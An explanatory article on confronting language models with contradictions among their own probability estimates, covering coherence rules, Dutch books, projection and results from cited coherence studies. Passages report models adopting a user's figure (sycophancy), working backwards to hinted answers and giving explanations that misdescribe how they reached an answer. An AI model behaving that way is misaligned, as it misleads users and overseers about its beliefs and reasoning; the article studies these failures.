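# Confronting an AI system with the implications of its own stated beliefs

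## What does it mean to confront a model with its own beliefs?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, will estimate the probability of almost anything a user asks about, such as a recession, a drug passing its trial, or a war ending by spring. Each estimate limits which others are consistent with it. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, its answer implies a 30% chance of a dry day. Confronting a model with its own beliefs means working out another probability that follows from the ones it has given, showing it the result, and asking whether it stands by its original answers. The procedure is simple, but the model's response is hard to interpret, because a model that changes its answer may have reconsidered the question or may only have gone along with the user.

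### An exchange about wheat

Suppose a user wants to know whether wheat will cost more than $300 a tonne at the end of June. The main worry is that a large exporter will ban wheat exports before then. Call the ban A and the high price B. The user asks a model four questions, each in a fresh conversation so that no answer can influence another. The model gives the ban a probability of 0.30. It gives the high price a probability of 0.50 if the ban happens, 0.10 if it doesn't, and 0.40 when the question doesn't mention the ban.

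These are four *probability judgments*, numbers that a person or model gives for how likely something is. The 0.50 and the 0.10 are *conditional probabilities*. P(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens, and P(B|not A) is the probability of B if A doesn't happen. "Not A", the event that no ban comes, is the *complement* of A. Its probability has to be 0.70, since the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1. P(B) is an *exceedance probability* because B is the event that a quantity exceeds a stated threshold. Expressed as odds, it gives the *exceedance odds*, which for 0.40 are 2 to 3.

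The high price can come about with a ban or without one, so the first three numbers settle the fourth:

P(B) = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22

The 0.22 is an *implication* of the model's judgments, meaning a further probability (or a limit on one) that follows from those already given. It doesn't match the 0.40. So the user writes back:

> You put the chance of an export ban at 30%. You gave a 50% chance of the price ending up above $300 if there is a ban, and 10% if there isn't. Together those imply a 22% chance of a price above $300, but when I asked you directly you said 40%. Do you stand by all four numbers? If not, which would you change, and why?

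That message is the *confrontation*.

The wheat numbers are invented, but *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) looked for a mismatch with the same structure in seven current models. Potash gave each model short sets of made-up records with a known correct answer, and asked in separate calls for the probability itself and for the quantities needed to compute it. Potash did not show the models the gap between the two. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and computed answers differed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, so eighteen points is a large gap. But it is realistic. On a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), the wheat gap is 0.86, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small fast model, averaged 0.80 on one of the harder groups of items.

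### Coherent and still wrong

A set of probability judgments is *coherent* if it follows the rules of probability, and *accurate* if its numbers are close to what happens or to a known correct probability. The wheat judgments are incoherent. Replacing 0.40 with 0.22 would fix that, but it might not make them more accurate or more useful to someone who trades wheat.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent. The wheat example can be made to show the same problem more realistically. Suppose the exporting government has already drafted the ban, and a well-informed observer would put its chance at 0.75. With the same two conditional probabilities, P(B) is then 0.40. The model's direct answer was right, and its 0.30 for the ban was the mistake.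 A model that changes 0.40 to 0.22 becomes coherent by discarding its one good estimate of the price. If wheat does end June above $300, that change raises the squared gap between forecast and outcome from 0.36 to 0.61. Forecasters average this gap over many questions to get the *Brier score*, where lower is better.

So at least one of the four numbers must change, but the implication doesn't determine which. Lowering P(B) to 0.22 would restore coherence, as would raising the chance of a ban to 0.75 or raising P(B|not A) to about 0.36. Raising P(B|A) alone would not be enough, since even a value of 1 would bring the implied P(B) only to 0.37.

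Potash's results suggest that no fixed rule will identify which of a model's conflicting answers is better. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself badly, the figure computed from its component answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller error on average. Always preferring the computed figure would therefore tend to improve Gemini's answers and worsen Haiku's. The size of the contradiction is still informative, because in all seven models larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer.

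### How a model might reply

Faced with the user's message about wheat, a model has roughly these options.

- It can go back to the evidence and revise whichever judgment has the least behind it. Perhaps the 0.40 reflected a general sense that wheat prices jump around, with no thought for how unlikely the ban was. Perhaps the 0.30 was the guess.
- It can adjust the arithmetic and reconsider nothing, writing 0.22 over 0.40 because that makes the sum come out.
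- It can adopt the figure the user displayed. Had the user slipped and typed 32%, the model would have answered 32%.
- It can defend the contradiction, for instance by explaining that the direct answer takes in the broader picture and that all four numbers can stand. They can't.
- It can reject the derivation. That would be a mistake here, but it is the correct reply when the user has miscalculated, or when the questions were not about the same event (a ban "before June" in one conversation and "this year" in another).

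Adopting a figure because the user displayed it is *sycophancy*, which means shifting toward what the user seems to believe or want by more than the information supplied justifies. A model that answers 0.32 when its own judgments give 0.22 has let a typing error move its answer by ten percentage points. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) similarly describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants. The paper also stresses that changing an answer is often right, and that the test is whether the support available at the time justified the change, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct.

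Confrontation does not fit neatly into the usual research categories. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates messages that only press the model ("are you sure?") from messages that bring new evidence. The user's message about wheat does neither, because it contains no new facts about wheat but gives a reason that the model can check with one line of arithmetic. Findings about pressure and findings about evidence therefore each apply to it only partly.

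A model may reconsider the evidence, adjust its numbers to make them consistent, or simply adopt the figure the user displayed. All three can produce the same reply, in which the model agrees that its direct estimate was too high, accepts 22%, and adds a sensible paragraph about export policy. Telling them apart requires knowing what the model would have answered if the user had displayed a different figure, which a single transcript doesn't show.

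A model's explanation of its judgment is weaker evidence than it looks. Experiments on this point agree fairly well, though they concern factual and mathematical questions and so bear on probability judgments only indirectly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given a hint about the answer to a hard maths problem, the model sometimes worked backwards, producing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. It also misdescribed how it did easy sums, saying that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one when it had estimated the total and, in parallel, calculated the last digit.

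Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared what eight models wrote when a document contradicted the correct answer to a question. A model might accept the document under one set of instructions and reject it under another. In the 71 pairs where the answers were opposite, the written reasoning scored 0.784 for similarity, close to the 0.817 for pairs where the answer stayed the same and far above the 0.140 for unrelated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote both times that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer, a discoverer of a 1965 comet and a guitar teacher, then accepted that he was a politician in one case and rejected it in the other. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably along with its answer, though some of the other models contributed very few pairs.

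In the user's message, a figure from somebody else and the reminder "you said" deserve particular suspicion. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints toward wrong answers in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) and examined the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the models' reasoning acknowledged its influence 53.9% of the time. When the hint was a claim that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation, this fell to 35.5%, the lowest rate for any type of hint. The rates depend heavily on the grading method, and a second automated method put them at 97.3% and 68.6%. By either method, many models switched to an answer attributed to them and gave some other reason.

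### In what sense a model has beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers mean it literally when they ascribe degrees of confidence to models. They also argue that such states plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods might fail to measure them even if they exist. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that something inside a model would have to meet to count as a belief, and leave open whether anything meets them. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which avoids settling the question.

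A more modest sense of belief is enough for studying what confrontation does. Here, a model's belief is a degree of confidence that helps an observer predict what the model will answer and choose across many different prompts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models have beliefs in this sense. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of several hundred cases, such as patients who might have kidney disease and players in a game of hidden roles. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, one number inferred per case predicted the responses well, and a single probability stated by the model recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. The stated probability recovered much less for weak models.

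A model's stated probability is a measurement of its belief, and how well it reflects that belief depends on the model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a stated probability might be text unconnected to anything else the model does, which is why it matters whether revising the number also changes the model's decisions. They also note that a decision maker can sincerely hold an inaccurate belief, so the 0.30 for the export ban could be badly wrong and still be what the model believes.

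It is also unclear whether these beliefs belong to the model or to a single conversation. The four wheat numbers came from four conversations, and Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to the individual conversation thread, not to the model in the abstract. Smolin and Wilder have some evidence for this view. They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for probabilities. About half the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with which stretch of reasoning came before. Different conversations with one model still tended to agree, so it makes sense to speak loosely of the model's beliefs. But the conversation in which the user objects to the 0.40 may not be one in which the model said 0.40. Unless the earlier conversations are in its context, the model has only the user's word for what it said in them.

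### Why the question matters

People have begun to rely on these numbers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question in the summer 2026 season on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, but that the difference was far from statistically significant. AI performance is less settled on conditional questions, which Alexander puts first among the remaining challenges. People making plans need answers to these questions, such as how likely the high price is if the ban comes.

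De Neufville, who works with a company that builds forecasting agents, remarks in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that these agents now understand that probabilities add to 100%. Potash's results support this for the simplest checks, which nearly every model passed. The failures came when an answer depended on an uncertain intermediate event, as the wheat price depends on the ban.

Contradictions between forecasts can also be found long before the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar asked for probabilities about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody can score those forecasts for accuracy yet, but at every distance they contradicted one another enough that someone betting against them at the odds they implied could make a profit of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did.

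The same goes for much of what people would like to ask an advanced AI system, including the likely effects of its own plans. Potash notes that many proposals for safer AI rely on probability judgments. One is Scientist AI, a design from the organisation LawZero for a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. Such a system can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence. If the two answers differ, the one an overseer gets depends on how the overseer broke up the question.

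## How are the implications of probability judgments worked out?

The implied 22% in the wheat example took one line of arithmetic, and most implications worth showing a model take little more. Some rules fix a further probability exactly, while others only limit it. Some popular shortcuts produce a precise figure that the judge never committed to, so using one in a confrontation can lead to a false accusation of contradiction.

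### The basic rules

The simplest rules involve no conditional probabilities. In the table, A is again the export ban, with a stated probability of 0.30, and B is a wheat price above $300 at the end of June, with a stated probability of 0.40.

| Rule | Requirement | Wheat example |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1 | No ban: 0.70 |
| Partition | If exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities sum to 1 | If a price below $250 has 0.25, a price from $250 to $300 has 0.35 |
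| Nested events | If C can't happen without B, P(C) is at most P(B) | A price above $350: at most 0.40 |
| A and B | At most the smaller of P(A) and P(B); at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative | Between 0 and 0.30 |
| A or B | At least the larger of P(A) and P(B); at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater | Between 0.40 and 0.70 |

"A and B" can't be more probable than either A or B alone, since a ban and a high price can't happen together unless each of them happens. The lower limit is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. If the ban had a probability of 0.80 and the high price 0.70, the probability of both would be at least 0.50, the amount by which their sum exceeds 1.

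A range from 0 to 0.30 is wide, but one conditional judgment narrows it to a point. The model gave the high price a probability of 0.50 if the ban happens, so

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

The same multiplication gives 0.15 for a ban without a high price, 0.07 for a high price without a ban, and 0.63 for neither. Exactly one of the four outcomes must occur, so their probabilities sum to 1. Adding the probabilities of the two outcomes in which wheat is expensive gives the 0.22. This step applies the law of total probability.

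Nothing obliges the user to solve for P(B), though. A user who trusts the 0.40 can keep it and solve for the chance of a high price without a ban:

P(B|not A) = (0.40 − 0.15) / 0.70 ≈ 0.36

The user would then tell the model that its other answers imply 36%, not the 10% it gave. Solving for the probability of the ban in the same way would produce a message that the model's other answers imply 75%, not the 30% it gave. All three messages correctly describe the same contradiction, but each casts doubt on a different number. A user who derives P(B) and asks about the mismatch presents the other three judgments as reliable, perhaps without noticing.

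Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability around. Suppose a trader learns that wheat ended June at $310 and wants to know how likely it is that the exporter imposed a ban:

P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B)

The numerator is 0.15. Dividing it by the implied 0.22 gives 0.68, and dividing it by the 0.40 that the model stated directly gives 0.375. The contradiction now affects a question that the user never asked, because whether the trader concludes that a ban is probable depends on which of the model's answers goes into the formula.

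Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten such rules into automatic checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Some are versions of the rules above. Others include a check that two wordings of the same question get the same probability, and a check that P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) equals the probability that all three events happen. Bayes' rule has no check of its own, since the checks on conditional probabilities already cover it.

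### Finding everything that a set of judgments implies

Working through the rules one by one becomes unreliable with more than a few judgments, because an implication may depend on several rules at once. In 1854 George Boole posed the general problem of working out what a given set of probabilities implies about the probability of another event. The statistician Bruno de Finetti solved it for unconditional probabilities in what he called the fundamental theorem of probability. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, treat the theorem as a linear programme, a standard calculation for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints.

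The method starts by listing every combination of the events happening or not happening. For wheat there are four, from "ban and high price" to "neither". The probabilities of these outcomes are the unknowns. They can't be negative and they have to sum to 1, and each judgment adds an equation. For example, the 0.30 for the ban means that the probabilities of the two outcomes with a ban sum to 0.30. A conditional judgment also becomes a linear equation, because P(B|A) = 0.50 means that "ban and high price" has half the probability of "ban". The programme then finds the smallest and largest probabilities the new event could have. If the two are equal, the judgments imply a single number, and if they differ, the judgments imply a range. If no solution exists, the judgments are incoherent.

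Suppose the user had never asked about the price without a ban. The 0.30 and the 0.50 still fix the probability of "ban and high price" at 0.15, but the 0.70 probability of no ban can be split in any way between prices above and below $300, so P(B) can be anything from 0.15 to 0.85. The model's direct answer of 0.40 is within that range, so the same beliefs, if the model has any, would have passed the check.

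Lad and colleagues also extended the method to judges who give bounds or rankings, which is useful when a judge says its numbers were only rough. Suppose the model puts the probability of a ban only between 0.20 and 0.40, and keeps its two conditional probabilities. P(B) then has to lie between 0.18 and 0.26, so the direct answer of 0.40 is still well outside the range.

### Implications that need an added assumption

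A common shortcut for finding the probability of "A and B" is to multiply the two probabilities, which for wheat gives 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. This is valid only if the events are independent, and by the model's estimates they aren't, since a high price is five times as likely with a ban as without one. If the model had given only the 0.30 and the 0.40, the probability of both events could be anything from 0 to 0.30, so it would still be wrong to tell the model that it "believes" 12%.

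The same problem is harder to notice with continuous quantities. Suppose a model estimates how long it will take before fusion power supplies a tenth of a country's electricity, with a median of 10 years and a 90th percentile of 30 years. These estimates mean a 50% chance that the wait exceeds 10 years and a 10% chance that it exceeds 30, so the chance that it exceeds 50 can be at most 10%.

The probability is at most 0.10 by the nesting rule, since a wait of more than 50 years is also a wait of more than 30. It could be 0.10 if the model thinks that a project that misses the 30-year mark will also miss the 50-year mark, or 0 if the model is sure of success within 50 years. The strict implication is therefore only that the probability is between 0 and 0.10.

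To get a single probability that the wait exceeds 50, an analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution. Waiting times are often skewed, so a natural choice is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. On the log scale, the distance from the median of 10 to the 90th percentile of 30 is ln 3 = 1.099. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.282 standard deviations above the median, so one standard deviation is 1.099 / 1.282 = 0.857. The distance from 10 to 50 is ln 5 = 1.609, or 1.88 standard deviations. A bell curve has about 3% of its area beyond that point, so the odds of exceeding 50 are roughly 1 to 32.

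Other skewed curves pass through the same two points exactly, and they disagree about the tail:

| Curve | Chance of more than 50 years | Exceedance odds |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 1.8% | 1 to 55 |
| Lognormal | 3.0% | 1 to 32 |
| Log-logistic | 3.8% | 1 to 25 |
| Log-Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) | 4.8% | 1 to 20 |

All of these are reasonable choices, and the model's two answers give no reason to prefer one. Even with more percentiles, the tails can remain uncertain if the percentiles all come from the middle of the distribution. *Getting Started with SHELF*, the guide to a software package that fits curves to expert judgments, has an example in which experts agree that the quartiles for a candidate's share of the vote are 25%, 30% and 40%. The fitted 95th percentile ranges from 48.6% to 88%, depending on the curve. A fitted curve also may not match the judgments it was fitted to. The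 experts put the chance of a share of 25% or less at 0.25, but under the beta curve plotted in the guide it is 0.283.

So feedback that presents the 3% as the judge's own belief overstates what the judge said. Accurate feedback would be: "Your two answers are consistent with anything from 0 to 10%. A lognormal curve through them gives 3%. Is that close to what you think?" A judge who replies "no, more like 8%" has not contradicted either answer. Similarly, a model that says 8%, sees the 3%, and switches to 3% has not become more coherent, because both figures were consistent with its earlier answers. It may have learned something from the curve or deferred to it.

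Even a strict implication holds only if the judgments concern the events that the derivation assumes. In real forecasting questions, the deadline in the title can differ from the one in the detailed criteria. Paleka and colleagues give an example whose title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but whose criteria allow a landing up to December 31, 2030. Forecasts for these two deadlines can differ without being inconsistent.

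In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had one language model write the complements, partitions and nested versions of each question and another check them. They reviewed 50 approved sets of each kind by hand and found no errors, though with samples this small the true error rate for each kind could still be as high as 5.8%.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

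### Measuring incoherence with bets

Once a user has found a contradiction, it helps to know how large it is. The oldest approach treats each probability as a price. A judge who gives the ban 0.30 should be willing to sell for $30 a bet that pays $100 if the ban happens, or to buy the same bet at that price. A conditional probability sets the price of a bet with a refund if the condition fails. At the wheat model's own prices, a bettor can put together four bets that win $18 whatever happens:

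| Bettor's trade | Ban, high price | Ban, no high price | No ban, high price | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell for $40 a bet paying $100 on a high price | −60 | +40 | −60 | +40 |
| Buy for $12 a bet paying $40 on a ban | +28 | +28 | −12 | −12 |
| Buy for $50 a bet paying $100 on a high price, with a refund if there is no ban | +50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy for $10 a bet paying $100 on a high price, with a refund if there is a ban | 0 | 0 | +90 | −10 |
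| Total | +18 | +18 | +18 | +18 |

This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the judge's own stated odds on which the judge loses whatever happens. The last three trades amount to buying a $100 bet on a high price for $22, and the first amounts to selling the same bet for $40. The $18 is the difference between the two answers, 0.40 and 0.22, multiplied by $100.

De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews uses both directions of this result to test models. A search for the best possible Dutch book checks every implication of the stated probabilities at once, so probabilities that pass can't fail any other coherence test. Checking rules on a few events at a time can miss incoherence. For example, if a model gives three candidates for one seat a probability of 0.40 each, any two add up to a permissible 0.80, but all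 three add up to 1.20, which is more than the maximum of 1.

Andrews and Sarkar ran this search on models' forecasts of stock returns. They number the events i and the finest possible outcomes j. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the model's stated probability, and bᵢ is the stake on event i, meaning the amount the bet pays, with a negative stake for a bet against it. Their measure is

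ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

For any set of stakes, the inner part is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome. The outer part finds the stakes that maximize this profit. Without the limit on total stakes, anyone with a winning book could increase the profit without limit by repeatedly doubling every bet. In the wheat book the stakes add up to $340, so the profit is 5.3 cents per dollar staked.

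Their worked example, one of the more incoherent sets of answers they collected, concerns a stock's return on the next day, in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrower ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. A bettor with one dollar to stake buys a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one narrow bet and pays it out on the wide one. Otherwise, no bet pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, which is a third of 0.0334, or 0.01113 dollars.

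This profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single number. Moving each of the three numbers by 0.01113, to about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, removes the contradiction, and no smaller change would.

We can see why the two quantities agree by considering a game in which the bettor chooses stakes and an opponent, who wants to minimize the bettor's expected profit, chooses a probability for each outcome. The payoff is linear in both choices, so by the minimax theorem from game theory, the expected profit under best play is the same whoever goes first. If the opponent goes first, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole dollar on the event with the biggest gap between the stated probability and the opponent's. The opponent therefore picks the coherent probabilities that make the biggest gap as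 small as possible, and that smallest possible value is the distance by definition.

The distance ℓ gives a simple test for contradictions too small to be worth raising. If a coherent judge rounds to whole percentages, no probability moves by more than 0.005, so rounding alone can't push ℓ above 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which lowers the limit to 0.00005. Adding questions can raise ℓ but never lower it, so comparing two models requires asking both about the same events.

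Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by the size of a guaranteed profit too, but they limit it differently. Their bettor trades with a market maker, an automated dealer that starts from the forecaster's probabilities and moves each price as people trade. Pushing the price of an event from p to q earns log q − log p if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Each further trade earns less, so the total profit is finite. For an event with stated probability x and a complement with stated probability y, the largest guaranteed profit is

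V = −2 log( √(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y) )

Suppose the market gives an event a probability of x = 0.50 and its complement a probability of y = 0.60. The second probability implies 0.40 for the event, so the market quotes the event at both 0.50 and 0.40. The trader moves both quotes to a single price between them, chosen so that the profit is the same whether or not the event happens. This price is the average of the two quotes on the log-odds scale, about 0.4495. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.107 on the 0.50 quote and gains 0.117 on the 0.40 quote, for a profit of about 0.01. When x and y sum to 1, as they should, the quotes already agree and V is 0.

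Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more. They describe this threshold as equivalent to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency.

The two measures treat extreme probabilities differently. If a judge gives an event and its complement probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, they sum to 1.10, and if the judge gives 0.89 and 0.01, they sum to 0.90. Both sums miss 1 by 0.10, and the Dutch-book programme gives 0.05 for each pair, but V is about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. There is good reason to prefer V here, because the second pair implies odds on the event of about 8 to 1 in one answer and 99 to 1 in the other, which is a serious disagreement for anyone insuring against the complement. The Dutch-book programme has the advantage of covering every relation among the events in one calculation, whereas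 Paleka and colleagues apply V to one rule at a time and, for most rules, have to calculate it numerically.

### Repairing the numbers by projection

If the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities measures incoherence, an obvious repair is to move to that set. This repair, called *projection*, usually minimises the sum of the squared changes, which spreads the correction over the probabilities involved.

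Yuan and colleagues illustrate projection with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, since every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Projection changes both to 0.45, whereas raising the 0.40 to 0.50 or lowering the 0.50 to 0.40 would favour one forecast for no reason.

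Whether this helps depends on the true probabilities. If they are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts were off by 0.10 and are now off by 0.05. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and the projection made it less accurate. Yuan and colleagues conclude that any method that ignores the relative quality of the two forecasts runs this risk.

An older theorem seems to contradict them. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. The theorem covers every continuous scoring rule that rewards honest reporting, including the squared penalty behind the Brier score, and for that penalty projection finds such a forecast. In the election example the penalties, summed over the two questions, are:

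| Outcome | Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 | Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Doesn't win by 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The repaired forecasts do better in every row, including the one where the 0.40 was correct. The theorem and the warning are compatible because the theorem concerns the total squared error. When the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, projection makes the first forecast worse by 0.05 and the second better by 0.05. Because the second was much further off, correcting it reduces the squared error by more than the change to the first adds, and the total falls from 0.040 to 0.025. In this case the repair helps a user who needs both forecasts, but gives a worse answer to one who only wants to know whether the candidate will win by 1%.

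The guaranteed gain is also small. The actual gain is at least the sum of the squared changes, here 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and equals that sum in two of the three outcomes. Halving the contradiction would cut the guaranteed gain to a quarter. It is therefore unsurprising that the Brier score improved by only 2.8% when Yuan and colleagues projected thousands of real forecasts.

In the wheat example, projection can change the wrong judgments and leave the mistaken one alone. Suppose, as before, that the model's only mistake was the 0.30 for the ban, which should have been 0.75. The theorem applies to plain events, so the two conditional judgments first have to be converted to joint ones: 0.15 for a ban with a high price and 0.07 for a high price without a ban. These should sum to P(B), which is 0.40, but they fall short by 0.18. Projection divides the shortfall equally among the three numbers,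 changing them to 0.21, 0.13 and 0.34, and leaves the ban at 0.30.

So the one wrong judgment remains, while the correct 0.40 for the high price falls to 0.34. The conditional probabilities, which were also correct, rise from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 0.10 to about 0.19. The adjusted probabilities are coherent, and their total penalty is lower than before in every outcome, as the theorem implies. They would still mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a ban was coming or how much difference it would make.

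The repaired probabilities also depend on the scoring rule. For the pair 0.89 and 0.01, minimising squared changes gives the event a probability of 0.94, while the log-odds average of Paleka and colleagues gives about 0.97. Both repairs are coherent, and neither is preferable on the basis of the original numbers alone.

The evidence behind each number could give a reason to change one forecast and not the other. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the forecast about a 1% win might rest on nomination procedures and party management, and the forecast about a 5% win on the economy and the polls. Someone who read both lines of reasoning might see that one left out something important, and correct only that forecast. Projection can't do this because it uses only the probabilities, whereas a confrontation gives the judge a chance to go back to the evidence.

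## How coherent are models before anyone gives them feedback?

Showing a model a contradiction can help only if the contradiction comes from the model's judgment rather than from random variation in a single answer. Models often contradict themselves when asked related questions in separate conversations. How badly they do so depends on the model, the kind of question and the method used to elicit a number, and some of the contradiction disappears when the questions are repeated.

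### Seven models and the law of total probability

The test closest to the wheat example is Potash's. One of its items concerns an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The prompt states that claims of this kind are true 30% of the time, that 65% of news sources are careful, and that careful sources report correctly 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. It also gives the sources' track records and three current reports, which disagree. In five separate calls, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers fit together:

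0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The Gazette's character, which the model has to infer, has the role that the export ban had for wheat.

Potash measures, in log-odds, the gap between a model's direct answer and the figure computed from its other answers. For probabilities near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Across 90 items, the average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.12.

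These averages combine easy and hard problems. When the prompt stated every number and the problem was a plain calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. Gaps grew when the prompt used words such as "usually" or "most sources". Vague wording was not the main difficulty, though, since six of the seven models stayed at 0.11 or below on a verbally described machine fault with three possible causes. Gaps were largest for claims that are true only if several linked sub-claims are all true, when sources of mixed reliability reported on each sub-claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.64 on these problems, and Haiku's 0.80 also came from them.

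DeepSeek V4-Pro made one mistake that illustrates a correctable contradiction. The prompt gave a table of 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some charged slowly and some fast, and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly regardless of which line it came from. The correct answer is 0.605. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. That rate is higher because most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked much better. DeepSeek had given the correct value for every component of the calculation, and combining those values gives 0.605. A user who pointed out the mismatch would be identifying a definite mistake that the model could fix using its other answers.

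Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used 400 to 500 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek, which came third in coherence, used about 16,900. Because these models come from different developers, Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers.

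### Noise and persistent incoherence

Suppose a model's judgments about wheat are coherent on average but vary from one answer to the next. Its direct answers average 0.22, which is what its other judgments imply, but it occasionally says 0.40. A user who gets 0.40 finds a contradiction and shows the model the implied 0.22. The model then lowers its answer, so the confrontation seems to have worked. But the model had no mistaken judgment to correct, and asking again would probably have produced a lower number too.

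Now suppose a model answers about 0.40 every time, while its other answers consistently imply 0.22. Asking again doesn't remove the inconsistency. This is the only case where a confrontation has something to correct and where a revision shows that the confrontation had an effect.

To tell the two cases apart, Potash asked some items in three wordings ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that..."). The gap for item *i* in wording *k* is modelled as a fixed part plus noise:

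rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

The spread of the three gaps around their average gives an estimate of the noise variance, σ². Averaging three gaps leaves a third of that variance in place, so the squared persistent gap is

mean of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3

where r̄ᵢ is an item's average gap over the three wordings. If the gaps on one item are 0.9, −0.6 and 0.3, their average is 0.2, but σ²/3 is 0.19, far more than 0.2² = 0.04, so there is no sign of anything persistent. If they are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.8, the correction is tiny, and almost all of the gap persists. Potash applies the correction to all items together.

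| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Persistent share of squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 23% |

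(The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it is a root-mean-square, which gives large values more weight, and because it comes from a smaller set of items.)

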